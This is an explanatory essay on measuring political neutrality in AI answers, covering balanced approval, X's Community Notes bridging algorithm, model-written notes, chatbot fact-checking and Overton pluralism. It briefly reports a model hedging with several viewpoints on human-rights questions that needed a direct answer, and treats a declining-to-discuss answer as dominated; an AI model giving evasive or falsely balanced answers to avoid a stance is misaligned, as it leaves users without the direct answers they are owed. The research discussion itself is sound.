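In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for questions about values that doesn't require a neutral viewpoint. Drawing on research on mediation, they argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. They therefore define a neutral answer as one that people on each side approve of as much as possible, and about equally. Developers' own tests compare how a model treats matching requests, whereas this standard measures approval among people who disagree.

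People on each side rate how strongly they agree that they approve of an answer, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), and the average of those ratings is that side's approval score. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer scores higher with one side without scoring lower with the other. The answer with maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores.

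Suppose a user asks whether the tax bill should pass, and people on each side rate three possible answers.

| Answer | Supporters' score | Opponents' score | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the bill | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Gives the best case for each side | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Declines to discuss it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |

The refusal has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, but both sides prefer the two-sided answer, so the refusal is "dominated" and excluded. Of the remaining answers, the two-sided one has the smallest gap and is selected. Without this restriction to the frontier (the answers that are not dominated), a developer could achieve perfect neutrality by giving answers that both sides dislike equally.

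The rule can still give odd results when there are few answers. If one answer scored (0.90, 0.60) and another scored (0.58, 0.61), both would be on the frontier, and the rule would pick the second. One side would lose 0.32 so that the other could gain 0.01. A rule that maximised the lower of the two scores would pick the first. Stray and colleagues also tried that rule and got similar results on their data.

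They tested the idea on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some strongly partisan. Five models answered each question in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. Then 7,434 people gave their own positions on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The dataset is called PARETO.

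| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

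The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and had maximum equal approval on 12. Each side's approval of it was only about 0.06 lower than for an answer that argued that side's case. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to the other side appearing at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers that there were no "two sides of this coin".

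The default answers of four of the five models leaned liberal, GPT-5.4's most of all. Grok's pleased the two sides almost equally on average, but neither side very much, and they reached the frontier on only one issue in twenty.

These scores are averages of ratings, not percentages of people. A score of 0.75 corresponds to "agree", so 0.68 is fairly mild approval. The winners on particular issues are less certain than the overall averages because each type of answer got only about 186 ratings per issue, divided between the two sides. A gap of a few hundredths could easily be chance.

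Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The study is therefore good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can approve of the same answer about it, but it provides no evidence that their approval can identify a misleading claim.

Participants also rated how fair each answer was, and they rated answers that argued only their own side about as fair as balanced ones, with the balanced answers scoring lower by 2% or less. This suggests that one side's approval is weak evidence of fairness, so the standard depends on requiring the other side's approval too.

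### How bridging selects corrections on X

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, already uses approval from opposing sides to choose factual corrections. Contributors write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). At first, X showed a note if a large enough share of raters found it helpful. In February 2022, it switched to bridging, which selects content that gets high ratings from people who usually disagree.

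The algorithm tries to explain every rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the general tendency of all raters to approve, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, which captures approval that shared viewpoints don't explain. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, without data on which party a rater supports, and the inferred viewpoints correspond closely to left and right.

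Suppose μ and i_u add up to 0.4 for every rater, and raters' viewpoints are either 0.8 or −0.8. A partisan note with a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness score of 0.1 will get a predicted rating of 0.9 from its own side (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 0.1 from the other (0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.8). A note with no slant and a helpfulness score of 0.45 will get 0.85 from both. If nine in ten raters came from the partisan note's side, its average rating would be 0.82, almost as high as the unslanted note's, but its helpfulness score would still be 0.1.

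To be published, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some other checks. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero:

i_n = r × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

In this formula, k is the number of ratings and r is the average approval left after allowing for raters' generosity and viewpoint. A note with an r of 0.5 is good enough in principle, but it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post.

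Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared Community Notes before and after the switch to bridging. Contributors became less clearly divided into two opposing camps, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators gave higher average scores to notes from after the switch, but the difference was not statistically significant in a sample of 160. Bridging also left more notes without a verdict than majority rule did, which Bertani and colleagues describe as trading coverage for broader agreement. Other things on the platform changed at the same time, so the comparison can't show that the new algorithm caused any of these differences.

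### Notes written by a model

X now lets outside developers submit notes written by models, and human contributors rate them in the usual way. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes one such system, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026. A Grok model searched for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The paper uses 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes the system published with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

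On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the model's notes higher than the human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was about 0.10 for both left-leaning and neutral raters, but only 0.01 for right-leaning raters. The curve that Li and Bakker fitted to the data implies that raters far enough to the right preferred the human notes.

X published 13% of the model's notes and 18% of the human ones. This comparison is unfair to the model because X let the model write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the model's notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes averaged 0.21 and the human ones 0.18.

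Raters can also say what they liked or disliked. In critical ratings, they called the model's notes argumentative or biased 15% of the time, compared with 22% for human notes. But they were more likely to say that the model's notes weren't needed (37% against 26%), often when the model had treated a joke or a personal opinion as a misleading claim. The model evidently wrote in a more neutral tone than people did, but it was worse at recognising when there was nothing to correct. Recognising this matters more than tone when judging whether "a tax cut for the rich" is misleading.

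### Can both sides approve a falsehood?

If supporters and opponents of the tax bill all mistakenly believed that a typical household saves $3,450, both sides could rate an answer with that figure highly. Their approval would make the mistake harder to notice.

People can trust a wrong answer from a source on the other political side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports experiments in which 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about them and then rated them again. One version of the chatbot had left-leaning instructions and news sources, and the other had right-leaning ones. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

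| Headline | Change in trust after a correct verdict | Change in trust after a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.96 and −1.02 |
| False | −0.78 and −0.85 | +0.45 and +0.27 |

Each cell gives the results of the first and second experiments. The chatbot's politics made little difference. The main exception was in the first experiment, where trust rose less when a chatbot that seemed politically distant from the user confirmed a true but uncongenial headline.

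This suggests that an accurate model can change a user's mind without sharing their politics, which is encouraging for corrections. But wrong verdicts on true headlines lowered trust about as much as correct ones raised it. The chatbots' mistakes were not random, and the headlines they got wrong may have been unusually unclear. Even so, participants were not very good at spotting the errors, so their trust was a poor guide to accuracy.

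Stray and colleagues expect competition between the two sides to provide some protection, because people will mark down their opponents' misleading arguments and a model that seeks approval from both sides will have to drop them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a review of the first four years of Community Notes, provides some support for this. It describes research in which people with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others, with no notable loss of quality. Laprevotte also cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate.

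This defence works for the average-household claim as long as somebody opposes the bill, because opponents have an incentive to find the median and complain that the $3,450 figure is misleading. If both parties backed the bill, nobody would have that incentive, and raters might never learn that the median is $500. Stray and colleagues leave the question of whether their standard promotes true beliefs to future research.

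### Can one side block an accurate correction?

Bridging has the opposite problem when raters reject accurate notes for political reasons. Research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found that contributors were more likely to call a note unhelpful if its author was on the other side, and that partisanship often predicted their judgment better than the note's content did. They also cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which reported that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election were never shown to users.

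Opponents can also remove a note after it has appeared. Columbia Journalism Review describes a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A note refuting the claim earned Helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status.

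In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), researchers reran X's algorithm without ratings from people they classified as politically dissimilar. Scores rose most for notes that had appeared and then disappeared. This fits the idea that partisan opposition removes good notes but doesn't prove it, because leaving out critics would also raise a bad note's score.

Simulations avoid this difficulty because the researchers decide in advance which notes are helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) fed X's algorithm ratings from 10,750 simulated raters. Even when all the raters were honest, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes under every realistic set of conditions. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published no helpful notes. The exact percentages depend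 on the assumptions, but the results show that a fairly small minority could defeat the system.

Some notes go unpublished because they get too few ratings, not because raters disagree. Laprevotte looked at notes that had passed every main check except the helpfulness threshold, and found that a third of them had ratings that were good enough but too few in number. He proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as that of several notes X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule would have published almost 36,000 more notes. A sample of raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's algorithm had published. The rule would help good notes that few people had seen, but a determined group of opponents could still block a good note.

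Hiding political identities might help as well. In an experiment reported in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), 432 people wrote notes alone and then revised them in pairs. On a ten-point scale, experts scored the joint notes 0.76 points higher than the solo notes when partners didn't know each other's party, and 0.16 points higher when they did. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second try, but both groups had one, so it can't explain the difference between them.

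For a public label on somebody's post, it may be reasonable to withhold many accurate notes to avoid publishing bad ones. A model answering a question is in a different position, because the user wants an answer immediately and silence isn't neutral. It also has no panel of raters, so it would have to predict what each side would approve of, and a model with a political lean might predict one side's reactions better than the other's.

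### Counting viewpoints

Another approach is to measure how many viewpoints an answer represents, whether or not people like it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced this goal as "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as reasonable. The paper acknowledges that pluralism may never be completely neutral but suggests it can be a fairer way to respond.

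Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this into a score. They grouped the opinions of 1,208 Americans on 60 questions into clusters, then calculated the share of clusters that each model's answer represented. If people had five distinct views of the tax bill and an answer represented two, it would score 0.4. The eight models they tested averaged between 0.35 and 0.41.

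These low scores may partly reflect how the researchers asked the question. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the benchmark's automated judge estimates whether a user would feel that the *whole* answer represents their view. An answer that takes one side can therefore score higher with that side's supporters than a balanced answer that includes their view among several.

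Coverage and equal approval can favour different answers. Stray and colleagues point out that adding a viewpoint never lowers a coverage score but may lower approval by annoying one side or making the answer too long. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between coverage and political neutrality, so a model can seem neutral while leaving many views out. Flattery can also reduce coverage. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), models covered fewer viewpoints when they knew what the user believed.

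Coverage helps find omitted opinions. Someone who dislikes the bill because the government could have spent the money on hospitals might not find that view in an answer about who gains most. An approval score would show that this person was dissatisfied, but not why.

### When balance misstates the evidence

Suppose 40% of voters wrongly believe that the tax bill raises taxes on the middle class. A model could get a higher coverage score for including this belief, and an answer that presented it respectfully might please more people than one that called it false. Presenting a weak or false position as though its evidence were as good as its rival's is called false balance, which Fisher and colleagues list among the risks of pluralism.

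Models can also be too balanced on moral questions. Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers, although the researchers thought these questions needed a direct answer.

One proposed safeguard is to check an answer's validity as well as its coverage. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of people's views that an answer includes, and validity as the share of the answer's views that people actually support or consider defensible. If people hold five views and an answer presents four, of which three match, its coverage is 0.6 and its validity is 0.75. Inventing opinions to look balanced therefore lowers a model's validity score. But a popular falsehood would count towards both scores, because enough people support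 it.

Stray and colleagues reply more broadly that most controversial questions involve values, and that many apparent disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust. They would include any position that enough people hold, with exceptions such as incitement to imminent violence, because groups that feel excluded from democratic debate may turn against democracy. They also reject the idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind, since it would have to hide the facts most likely to change minds.

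This is a good argument for mentioning a widespread belief, but not for leaving it uncorrected. A model can mention the belief and correct it, but some people will approve of that answer less than of one that stops at "views differ". If approval were the only standard, the model would have a reason to leave out the correction.

The best solution is probably to first reject any answer that leaves readers with a false belief about the figures, and then use approval to choose among the rest. In the earlier example, the answer giving the best case for each side scored (0.66, 0.64). Suppose another version told readers that a typical family would save $3,450 and scored (0.72, 0.70). Using approval alone, researchers would choose this version over the accurate answer, but the factual check would rule it out first.

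Approval from both sides would then settle questions that can't be settled from the bill's figures, such as which comparison to put first or how to introduce a contested word like "fair". It could also help decide which omissions matter, a question that has no neutral answer under Fisher and colleagues' argument. If opponents mark an answer down for leaving out the 87% and supporters mark it down for leaving out the $500, the model has good reason to include both.
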